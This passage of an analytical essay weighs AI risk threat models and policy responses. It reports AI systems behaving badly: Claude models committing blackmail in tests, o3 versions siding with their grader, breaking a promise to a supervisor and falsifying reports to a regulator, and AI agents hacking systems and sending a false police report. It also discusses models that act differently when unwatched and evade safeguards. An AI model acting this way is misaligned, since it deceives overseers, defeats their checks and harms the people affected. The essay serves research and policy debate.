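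Kutasov and colleagues then tried less direct training examples, conversations in which a *user* faces an ethical dilemma and Claude gives thoughtful advice. Training on these reduced misbehaviour as much as the large set of direct examples did, with 1/28 of the data, and the resulting model had the best overall score on the broader checks. The quality of the advice mattered. Before the training, Claude had rewritten its answers to fit Anthropic's constitution, the document that describes how Claude should act and why. When the researchers skipped this step, the rate of misbehaviour was 19%.

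In another experiment, researchers trained a model on documents about the constitution and on stories of AIs behaving well. The rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%, even though the stories weren't specifically about blackmail. In a further test, the benefits of training on such documents lasted through later reinforcement learning that rewarded harmless behaviour.

These results weakly support Shlegeris. What the AI learned from giving advice carried over to situations in which it had to act for itself. The researchers could tell which training had this effect because they kept some tests separate from it. But they varied the situation much more than the model's capability, and they say they have no systematic evidence about how these methods will work on more capable models. None of the models they tested had a real opportunity to take over.

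The direct training is a small example of what Yudkowsky fears. A developer who looked only at the three temptations would have thought the problem nearly solved. Anthropic used this training for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which almost never committed blackmail in the test but misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5. Lindsey's team at Anthropic has also written that alignment training often generalizes poorly.

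Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, found that two models could receive identical alignment training and still adopt different values if they had earlier trained on documents discussing different specifications of how they should behave. This gives developers a way to influence what a model learns, but it also means they can't infer a model's values from the alignment examples alone.

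### Models that side with their grader

During reinforcement learning, an automated grader scores a model's answers. The model might learn to do what its developers want, or whatever it thinks the grader rewards. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, the two look the same in the model's behavior. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to tell them apart by changing what a model believes about its grader.

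They made two copies of a model and trained each on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. In one copy's documents, the grader prefers one style of computer code and OpenAI's leaders prefer another. In the other copy's documents, the preferences are reversed. The researchers then gave both copies ordinary coding tasks and measured

gap = (how often the first copy uses style A) − (how often the second copy uses style A)

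where A is the style that the grader prefers in the first copy's documents and the leaders prefer in the second's. If the gap is positive, the model sides with the grader. Having two opposed preferences is important. If the documents mentioned only the grader, a helpful model might adopt the grader's style because it assumed that users would like it too.

The researchers applied this method to four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different points in a training run that aimed at capability and included no safety training. They compared every pair of four authorities: the grader, users, OpenAI's leaders and an invented European law. With three features of coding style, six pairs and two directions, they needed 36 trained copies of each version, which they tested on 14 sets of coding tasks.

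On average, later versions sided more with the grader, whichever other authority it conflicted with. The gaps between the other authorities changed comparatively little. This makes it less likely that later versions were simply better at learning from the documents, because then the other gaps should have grown too. But the increase wasn't uniform, and the evidence for it was mixed on two of the four main sets of tasks.

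The researchers also tried the method on honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and then could finish its task only by breaking the promise. These are the rates at which it did so:

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

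In each case, the documents said that OpenAI's leaders wanted the opposite of what the grader rewarded. Believing that the grader rewarded finishing the task roughly doubled the early version's odds of breaking its promise, but multiplied the late version's odds by almost 70. A second test, which pressured the model to falsify reports to a regulator, showed a similar pattern.

To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three other models, each to please a known authority. On short programming tasks, the method identified the right authority every time. On other tasks, it did less well with the model trained to please users, which seemed to favour the grader slightly. They also tested a model that other researchers had trained to cheat. On one feature of coding style, it favoured the grader by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model.

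This study favours Yudkowsky, also weakly, because something that matters a great deal for safety testing changed during training. If a model is honest because it thinks a grader rewards honesty, its honesty in tests is weak evidence of how it will behave when it thinks nobody is grading it, or when the grader can no longer affect it. Training against its bad behaviour may only teach it more about what graders reward.

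But the study covers one training run of an older model, without the safety training a released model would have. Wanting a grader's approval is also very different from wanting to take over. And, as Shlegeris would hope, researchers found the problem in a model far too weak to take over, and can now measure whether a proposed remedy reduces it.

### What would change people's minds

People with opposite views could accept all of these results and still disagree almost as much. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* (2024) describes an eight-week project in 2023 that involved eleven people worried about AI and eleven sceptics, nine of whom were superforecasters. The participants read, argued and looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and would change their estimates of the risk.

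The worried participants' median estimate of the chance of extinction or permanent collapse from AI by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.1% to 0.12%. Many participants said they had changed their estimates for reasons other than the arguments. Three of the six worried participants who lowered theirs did so because AI risk had begun to get more attention from policymakers and the public after the release of GPT-4. Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the remaining gap, since both groups could summarize each other's arguments well.

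One of the best questions the participants found was whether METR or a similar group would discover that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown without human help. A "yes" would worry the sceptics more and a "no" would reassure the other side, but the participants expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap between the two sides.

A small figure was likely, because if you expect a future result to raise your estimate on average, you should raise it already. So a result that would move you a lot must either be unlikely or come with a good chance of moving you the other way. The Forecasting Research Institute gives the example of a sceptic who puts the risk at 1% and thinks there is a 20% chance that some event will happen. The sceptic's estimate rises to 3.37% if it happens and falls to 0.41% if it doesn't, which averages out at 1% (0.2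 × 3.37 + 0.8 × 0.41 ≈ 1). The estimate more than triples if the event happens, but it is still far below 25%.

The two groups also wanted different kinds of evidence. The worried participants' best questions tended to be about alignment research, while the sceptics' were about lethal technologies and AI visibly seeking power, so the experiments on Claude and o3 are more likely to change the worried participants' views than the sceptics'. The sceptics generally weren't persuaded by theoretical arguments but would respond to real demonstrations of danger. AI agents have since broken into other companies' systems, so it would be worth asking the same people again.

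The two groups agreed much more about the distant future. The median sceptic gave a 30% chance of some very bad outcome from AI within a thousand years, and the median worried participant gave 40%. But the worried group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force deciding what happens in the world was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. If the sceptics are right, people would have four more centuries to find and correct mistakes, which would change even the problem Yudkowsky describes.

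The You On AI Field Guide's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that a September 2025 follow-up to the tournament found that both experts and superforecasters had greatly underestimated the speed of AI progress. The superforecasters had given only a 9.7% probability to benchmark results that then occurred. This is a reason to trust the sceptics' long timelines less, but it is hardly evidence about what goals AI will have.

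### How fast the conditions will change

The number of changes that researchers miss depends partly on how much AI improves between rounds of tests. MacAskill thinks that sudden leaps in intelligence now look unlikely, but that AI could still go from automating AI research to superintelligence in months or years. In a review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, Scott Alexander wrote that he didn't understand why they imagine an AI becoming dangerous too fast for anyone to notice (quoted in *What the discontinuity is, if not FOOM?*).

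Progress can be continuous and still too fast for people to test properly. Erdil and Kokotajlo discussed a software-only singularity in which AI makes ten years of progress in six months. At that rate, AI would advance by five years' worth of progress while a safety team spent three months testing a model, unless AI made the testing faster too. Erdil thinks such a singularity is unlikely in the next three years, and on his forecast people will probably have years to study near-human systems, while on Kokotajlo's they may have very little time. Anthropic's statement to investors that it had met its threshold for automated research is some evidence for the shorter period, although the company based that statement partly on models it had yet to build.

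### Observations that would favour each side

The two sides could say now how far each of the following results would move them, as the forecasters did.

These would favour Shlegeris's view that lessons can carry over:

- A safety method that researchers developed for one generation of models keeps working on the next few without changes, including on tests that nobody used in training.
- When a strong model misbehaves in a new way, researchers look again at weaker models and find the same behaviour there.
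- Models side with their graders less as they become more capable, and behave equally well when they have good reason to think that nobody is watching.
- Researchers train a model to evade several safeguards at once, and at least one safeguard nearly always catches it.

These would favour Yudkowsky's view that they will probably fail:

- Every tenfold increase in effective computing power brings strange new behaviour that weaker models don't show, even when researchers know what to look for. Shlegeris has said that this would lead him to expect more surprises.
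- Training removes bad behaviour from the tests but not from real use, and the difference grows as models become more capable.
- A single new ability, such as doing complicated reasoning without writing any of it down, defeats several safeguards at the same time.
- AI research speeds up so much that developers replace each model before anyone has finished testing it.

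## How the choice of threat model changes policy arguments

Most of those results are years away, but governments are already making AI policy. A government that expects superintelligence has reason to seek an international halt. One that trusts tests can require companies to set capability thresholds, and one that doubts both the tests and the prospect of superintelligence can help society recover from whatever goes wrong. Some of these policies undermine each other, so a government can't always hedge by combining them.

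### Acting before the evidence is in

In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write that governments face an "evidence dilemma" because AI improves quickly, while evidence about its risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. Governments may entrench measures that don't work if they act early, or leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait for conclusive evidence. More than 100 experts advised on the report, which makes no specific policy recommendations.

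In the year before its publication, the length of coding tasks that AI agents could reliably complete grew from under 10 minutes of a programmer's time to about half an hour. Even if that length only tripled each year afterwards, a law that took two years to pass would apply to agents that could do four or five hours' work. Tests have also become less reliable, because models more often recognize when someone is testing them.

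How long a government can reasonably wait before acting depends on whether a warning would come before the harm. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a threat has a 10% chance of being real and would then cause £100 billion of harm, and that a measure taken in time would prevent 40% of it. If a real threat has a 50% chance of doing its damage before the evidence is convincing, acting now is worth up to £2 billion more than waiting (0.1 × 0.5 × 0.4 × £100 billion). If that chance is only 5%, acting now is worth up to £200 million more. Better warning therefore reduces the need for expensive early measures.

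### Superintelligence and an international halt

MIRI thinks a superintelligence might give no warning, and on that view waiting for proof is the worst policy. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), by MIRI's Technical Governance Team, compares four ways the world could respond to advanced AI and rates the dangers of each, including "lock-in", which means getting stuck with harmful values or rulers, such as a stable global dictatorship.

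| Scenario | What happens | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Countries build the means to stop advanced AI development, then stop it | Low | Low | Low | Mid |
| US National Project | The American government races to build advanced AI and control it worldwide | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch | Private companies continue with little government intervention | High | High | Mid | Mid |
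| Threat of Sabotage | Countries hold each other back by threatening to sabotage AI projects | Mid | Low | High | Mid |

The team favours the halt, which would last until researchers could show that it was safe to resume, and that might take decades. The team considers Light-Touch, the closest to today's world, extremely unsafe. It also doubts that Light-Touch can last, because governments will want more control as AI becomes important to their armies and economies.

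These ratings are the team's own judgments, and the low ratings for a halt assume that it works. The team lists "difficult to implement" among the drawbacks of a halt, but this doesn't affect the ratings. If one large country secretly ignored the halt, the world would still face much of the danger of a race. A fairer comparison would rate the *attempt* to arrange a halt, including the cases where it fails.

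The Threat of Sabotage scenario requires AI projects to have enough security to keep out terrorists, but not so much that rival governments can't see what they are doing and interfere. If developers met Anthropic's recommended standard and kept out even teams backed by leading states, rivals would lose the ability to monitor and interfere that keeps this scenario stable. The same security measure can therefore reduce danger under one threat model and increase it under another.

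The team thinks people should be able to agree on building the off switch even if they disagree about ordering a halt. The switch would also help governments deal with terrorism and other national security threats. That is a good argument, but anyone who thinks tracking and controlling chips is harmful would object to the switch even if nobody ever ordered a halt.

### Capability thresholds in law

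People who want to act on measurable capabilities have had more success with legislators. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, became law in September 2025. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of these things:

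- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evading the control of its developer or user

New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature first passed it in June 2025, used a similar idea called "critical harm". The term covered at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage, caused by one of the same kinds of weapon or by an AI that committed a serious crime without meaningful human intervention. The Act also prohibited developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. The governor signed it that December after agreeing on amendments that brought it much closer to California's law, which has no such prohibition.

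The European Union's code of practice names four risks that developers of the most capable models must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers the same four areas. Under the EU's AI Act, a systemic risk can be a risk to public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole, and the EU doesn't set a minimum number of deaths.

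A threat can meet one of these definitions but not another. An AI-assisted attack that killed 60 people would count in California but fall far short of OpenAI's standard of thousands. A campaign that used chatbots to manipulate voters could count in Europe, but probably wouldn't in California unless it led to deaths or damage on the required scale. Gradual disempowerment would be very hard to fit into California's definition because it involves no single incident. The EU's definition is broad enough to include it, but a company would have to work out how to assess it.

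California requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, but lets them choose most of what it contains. A developer can change its framework as long as it publishes the new version and gives its reasons within 30 days. The law therefore makes it harder for a company to break a promise quietly, but doesn't stop it from replacing the promise with a weaker one. Someone who accepts MIRI's threat model would find this hopelessly inadequate, while someone who thinks the evidence is still poor would see it as a way to get better evidence without burdening developers much.

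### Scepticism and resilience

Narayanan and Kapoor think probabilities of extinction are too unreliable to guide policy. As an alternative, their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *AI as Normal Technology*, compares AI to electricity and the internet. They expect AI to transform society over decades. Factory owners, for example, took nearly 40 years to get much benefit from electricity, because they had to redesign their factories around it. Narayanan and Kapoor also think people can stay in control of AI without drastic policies.

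On this view, governments should focus on resilience, which means preparing to limit the damage when something goes wrong. For example, automated trading may have contributed to the "Flash Crash" of 2010, and regulators responded with new curbs such as circuit breakers that halt trading. Narayanan and Kapoor would take the same approach to AI, with early warning systems, mandatory accident reporting, and help for defenders who want to use AI.

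In "AI as Normal Technology", Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor oppose what they call nonproliferation, which includes export controls, licences to build powerful models and bans on releasing model weights. They doubt that governments could enforce these measures for long, because many organizations already know how to build capable models and training keeps getting cheaper. They also think the measures would make society more fragile. If only a few companies may offer powerful models, thousands of services will depend on the same ones, and an attacker who finds a flaw in one model can exploit it in every service that uses it. Computer worms spread widely in the 2000s partly because so many people used Microsoft Windows. Fewer independent researchers would be able to study the models, and governments that relied on restrictions would be badly prepared if a model's weights leaked.

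This argument about single points of failure is sound for some threats but supports the wrong policy for others. Suppose that each powerful model has a 2% chance per year of a serious failure, independently of the others. If a country's hospitals all depend on one model, they have a 2% chance of all failing together. If they are split among ten models, the chance that all ten fail together is negligible, but the chance that at least one fails rises to about 18%. So someone who fears that everything will break at once should want ten models, while someone who fears that a single escaped AI could destroy the world should want one or none.

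Resilience is clearly useful against many threats. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that restricting access to dangerous materials and equipment protects against bioterrorists whether or not they use AI. MIRI's team is more pessimistic because it thinks biological weapons are much easier to build than to defend against. If so, that is a reason to start on the defences early but not to rely on them alone.

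Narayanan and Kapoor think automated tools for finding security flaws tend to favour defenders, who can fix the flaws before anyone exploits them. They accept that restrictions might make more sense if this changed. OpenAI's Astra found two flaws that nobody had reported, and a software maker with the same model could have found them first. But a hospital that takes months to install the fix would still be exposed, so the defenders' advantage also depends on how quickly ordinary organizations can respond. AISI's simulated networks had nobody defending them, so the models' success there doesn't settle which side gains more.

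Resilience needs time to work. Society can learn from each failure if it has decades, as it did with electricity, but many of the defences won't be ready if it has only two years. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes that advanced AI will spread slowly and that controlling AI will be enough if people haven't aligned it. The group also wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates AI research and soon becomes superintelligent.

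### What happens if the threat model is wrong

Any of these policies could be a mistake. The table shows how each would turn out under three different accounts of the danger.

| Policy | Superintelligence is near and nobody can control it | The main dangers show up in tests | AI is normal technology |
|---|---|---|---|
| International halt | May prevent extinction, if countries comply | Prevents some disasters, but also blocks uses that safeguards would have made safe | People lose decades of benefits, and whoever enforces the halt gains a lot of power |
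| Required safety frameworks | May give some warning, but could reassure people falsely | Works if the tests are good and companies respond to them | Costs companies some time and money |
| Resilience, including open models | Makes a halt harder and puts dangerous AI in more hands | Limits the damage, but gives attackers better tools too | Works well |

The worst error is to rely on resilience when superintelligence is near, because nobody could correct it afterwards. An unnecessary halt would also do great harm, because people would die of diseases that AI might have helped to cure. Governments could lift the halt, but they might be reluctant to give up the powers they had used to enforce it. An unnecessary safety framework does much less harm, but of the three policies it is the most likely to look adequate when it isn't.

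A government could choose the policy whose worst outcome is least bad. It would then choose a workable halt no matter how unlikely superintelligence was, because no other outcome in the table is as bad as extinction. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer their own rule, that a policy should at least be harmless if its assumptions are wrong.

A halt does badly by that rule, but so does their own proposal to promote open models. They admit that this might make a potential superintelligence harder to control, and recommend doing so cautiously and being ready to change course. But a government that changed its mind could restrict only models that people hadn't already downloaded, so open release is much harder to reverse than most of the other measures they suggest.

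They also warn that compromise is unlikely to work where the policies conflict. For example, a government that restricted half of all powerful models might end up with a fragile, concentrated market and still fail to contain a dangerous AI.

### Measures that help under several threat models

There is more room for agreement on policies that don't decide who may have powerful AI. In November 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor published a joint statement with three authors of *AI 2027*, including Kokotajlo. Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* began with a workshop at which participants tried to find strong disagreements about the near future and, to their surprise, failed. The two groups support several of the same policies:

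- People should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned and not give it enough power to cause a catastrophe.
- AI should not have autonomous control of critical systems such as nuclear weapons, data centres or government decisions.
- Developers should disclose their safety measures, and independent auditors should test models both during training and at the end of it.
- Governments should employ people who understand AI well enough to follow what the industry is doing.
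- Governments should watch for companies that use AI to improve AI rapidly in secret.

The two sides can have different reasons for supporting the same policy. Narayanan and Kapoor want audits and accident reports partly to replace speculation with evidence. Kokotajlo and his co-authors worry that a company could automate its research and lose control of its AI before outsiders knew. An auditor who visits during training would help with both. Likewise, keeping AI away from a power grid's controls prevents accidents caused by unreliable software and makes it harder for a hostile system to attack the grid.

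The statement doesn't resolve the hardest disputes. It barely covers who may release model weights, and it includes no call for a halt. Kokotajlo's side also thinks alignment is essential for AI that matches top humans at virtually everything, because other ways of controlling such an AI would fail as it became superhuman. The two groups therefore agree on precautions for the next few years but disagree about whether those precautions will be enough later.

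Those years may not turn out as the groups expected. They agreed that until AI reached that level, it would mostly be a tool that couldn't work alone for long. Eight months later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. If Kokotajlo's forecast of automated AI research in 2027 is right, the shared measures are more urgent, but the period in which both sides thought they would be enough could also be short.

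### The White House accord

The American government has adopted a much weaker version of some of these measures. On 29 September 2026, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) point out in *AISN #83* that "super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred name for AI in general, so the accord's title doesn't mean that the White House has accepted MIRI's threat model.

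The accord has four layers: technical controls, internal monitoring, independent audits and board oversight. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) describes it as voluntary but "morally binding", with scope for legislation later. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

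*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the dates that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed on in December. By 31 December, each company is due to form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January, they are due to have minimum standards for those controls, and they aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance. The commitments are still voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

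None of these five commitments ties a test result to a consequence. An auditor could conclude that a model was dangerous, and the company could still release it without missing any of the deadlines. OpenAI's framework is stricter in this respect because it requires a halt in some circumstances, and OpenAI did pause some training in August.

The accord still has some value under most threat models, because even an audit that can't stop a release can produce evidence. The amount depends on what the auditors can see and whether they may publish it. Kokotajlo, Narayanan and their co-authors wanted audits during training, when a company can still change its plans. A single audit of a finished model would do much less to reveal secret automated research.

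### Two lawsuits with opposite aims

On 12 November 2026, four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco to stop them from developing or deploying new AI models (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*). The nonprofits rely on California's unfair competition law and argue that the companies endanger public health and interfere with other people's property, such as computer systems. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), the practices they call unlawful include developing superintelligence and using AI to improve itself. No court had ruled on the claims when that report appeared on 13 November.

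Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) combines recent incidents with warnings from leaders of AI companies. It begins with incidents in which AI agents hacked an online platform, got into an Australian government health database and sent a false report to the Philadelphia police. It then quotes Dario Amodei, who put the chance of AI going "really, really badly" at about 25%; Elon Musk, who warned of "civilization destruction"; and Sam Altman, who said in 2015 that AI would probably lead to the end of the world.

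These warnings are poor evidence of how likely extinction is. Altman's remark is more than ten years old, and Amodei's "really, really badly" could include outcomes far short of extinction. The complaint also cites the Google DeepMind paper by Shah and colleagues for its statement that AI could "permanently destroy humanity", although that paper leaves the new dangers of superintelligence for later work. But the quotations may be useful in court, because a company whose chief executive has publicly described a danger will find it hard to argue that nobody could have foreseen it.

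The hacking incidents are well documented, but a judge could respond to them with a narrower order than the requested freeze on all new models, such as one requiring the companies to secure their agents. The case for a freeze depends on the larger threat. If that threat is superintelligence, stopping five American companies wouldn't be enough without a global ban, though it might buy time or encourage governments to negotiate. Public Citizen, one of the plaintiffs, put bioweapons and cyberattacks in the title of its press release, *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI* (2026), perhaps because people find these threats easier to believe in.

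Two months earlier, other plaintiffs had sued to stop the companies from slowing down together. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) describes the case, which four paying AI chatbot users filed on 18 September. They say the companies broke antitrust law after Amodei called for a coordinated slowdown and the leaders of the other three publicly agreed. In their view, a slowdown would give subscribers less for their money. They do not object to a company slowing down on its own.

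That exception doesn't help much if the problem is competition, as Anthropic argued when it weakened its promise to pause. A joint pause would solve that problem, but the September plaintiffs say it is illegal. Their lawyer warned that AI "could kill us all" and blamed the danger on leaving safety to private agreements between powerful companies. The plaintiffs in both lawsuits therefore use the risk of extinction to support their case, one group to stop AI development and the other to keep rivals from agreeing to slow it.

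A government could resolve much of this conflict by organizing the slowdown itself or by giving companies permission to discuss one. Amodei's essay asked for this kind of help. Permission would be useful under several threat models, because companies might need to coordinate over a dangerous cyber capability as well as over superintelligence. But on the sceptics' view, a few large companies could use safety as an excuse to limit competition. Giving the permission public terms and an expiry date would reduce that risk.

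### Whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms

The November plaintiffs put hacked databases and the end of the world in one complaint, assuming that each makes people take the other more seriously. But many critics say that talk of extinction draws concern away from harms AI is already causing, such as discrimination and misinformation.

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested whether warnings about catastrophic risks make people less worried about immediate harms. In three experiments, they showed 10,800 people in the United States and Britain news headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, its immediate harms or its benefits. The headlines about catastrophic risks made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about immediate harms. Whichever headlines they saw, participants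 were much more concerned about the immediate harms.

This is good evidence against a simple version of the criticism, in which people have a fixed amount of worry to divide among the dangers. It is weaker evidence about the effects of years of news coverage, since the participants saw only a few headlines. It also can't show what happens to resources that really are limited, such as research money, a legislature's time or space in an official report.

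For example, the 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects. Bengio and colleagues left those subjects out of the 2026 edition when they narrowed its scope to risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. The new edition still covers several harms that people already suffer, including scams, blackmail and fake intimate images. They expect a separate United Nations panel to cover the broader concerns. Whether those concerns are neglected will depend on how much attention governments give to the panel's work.
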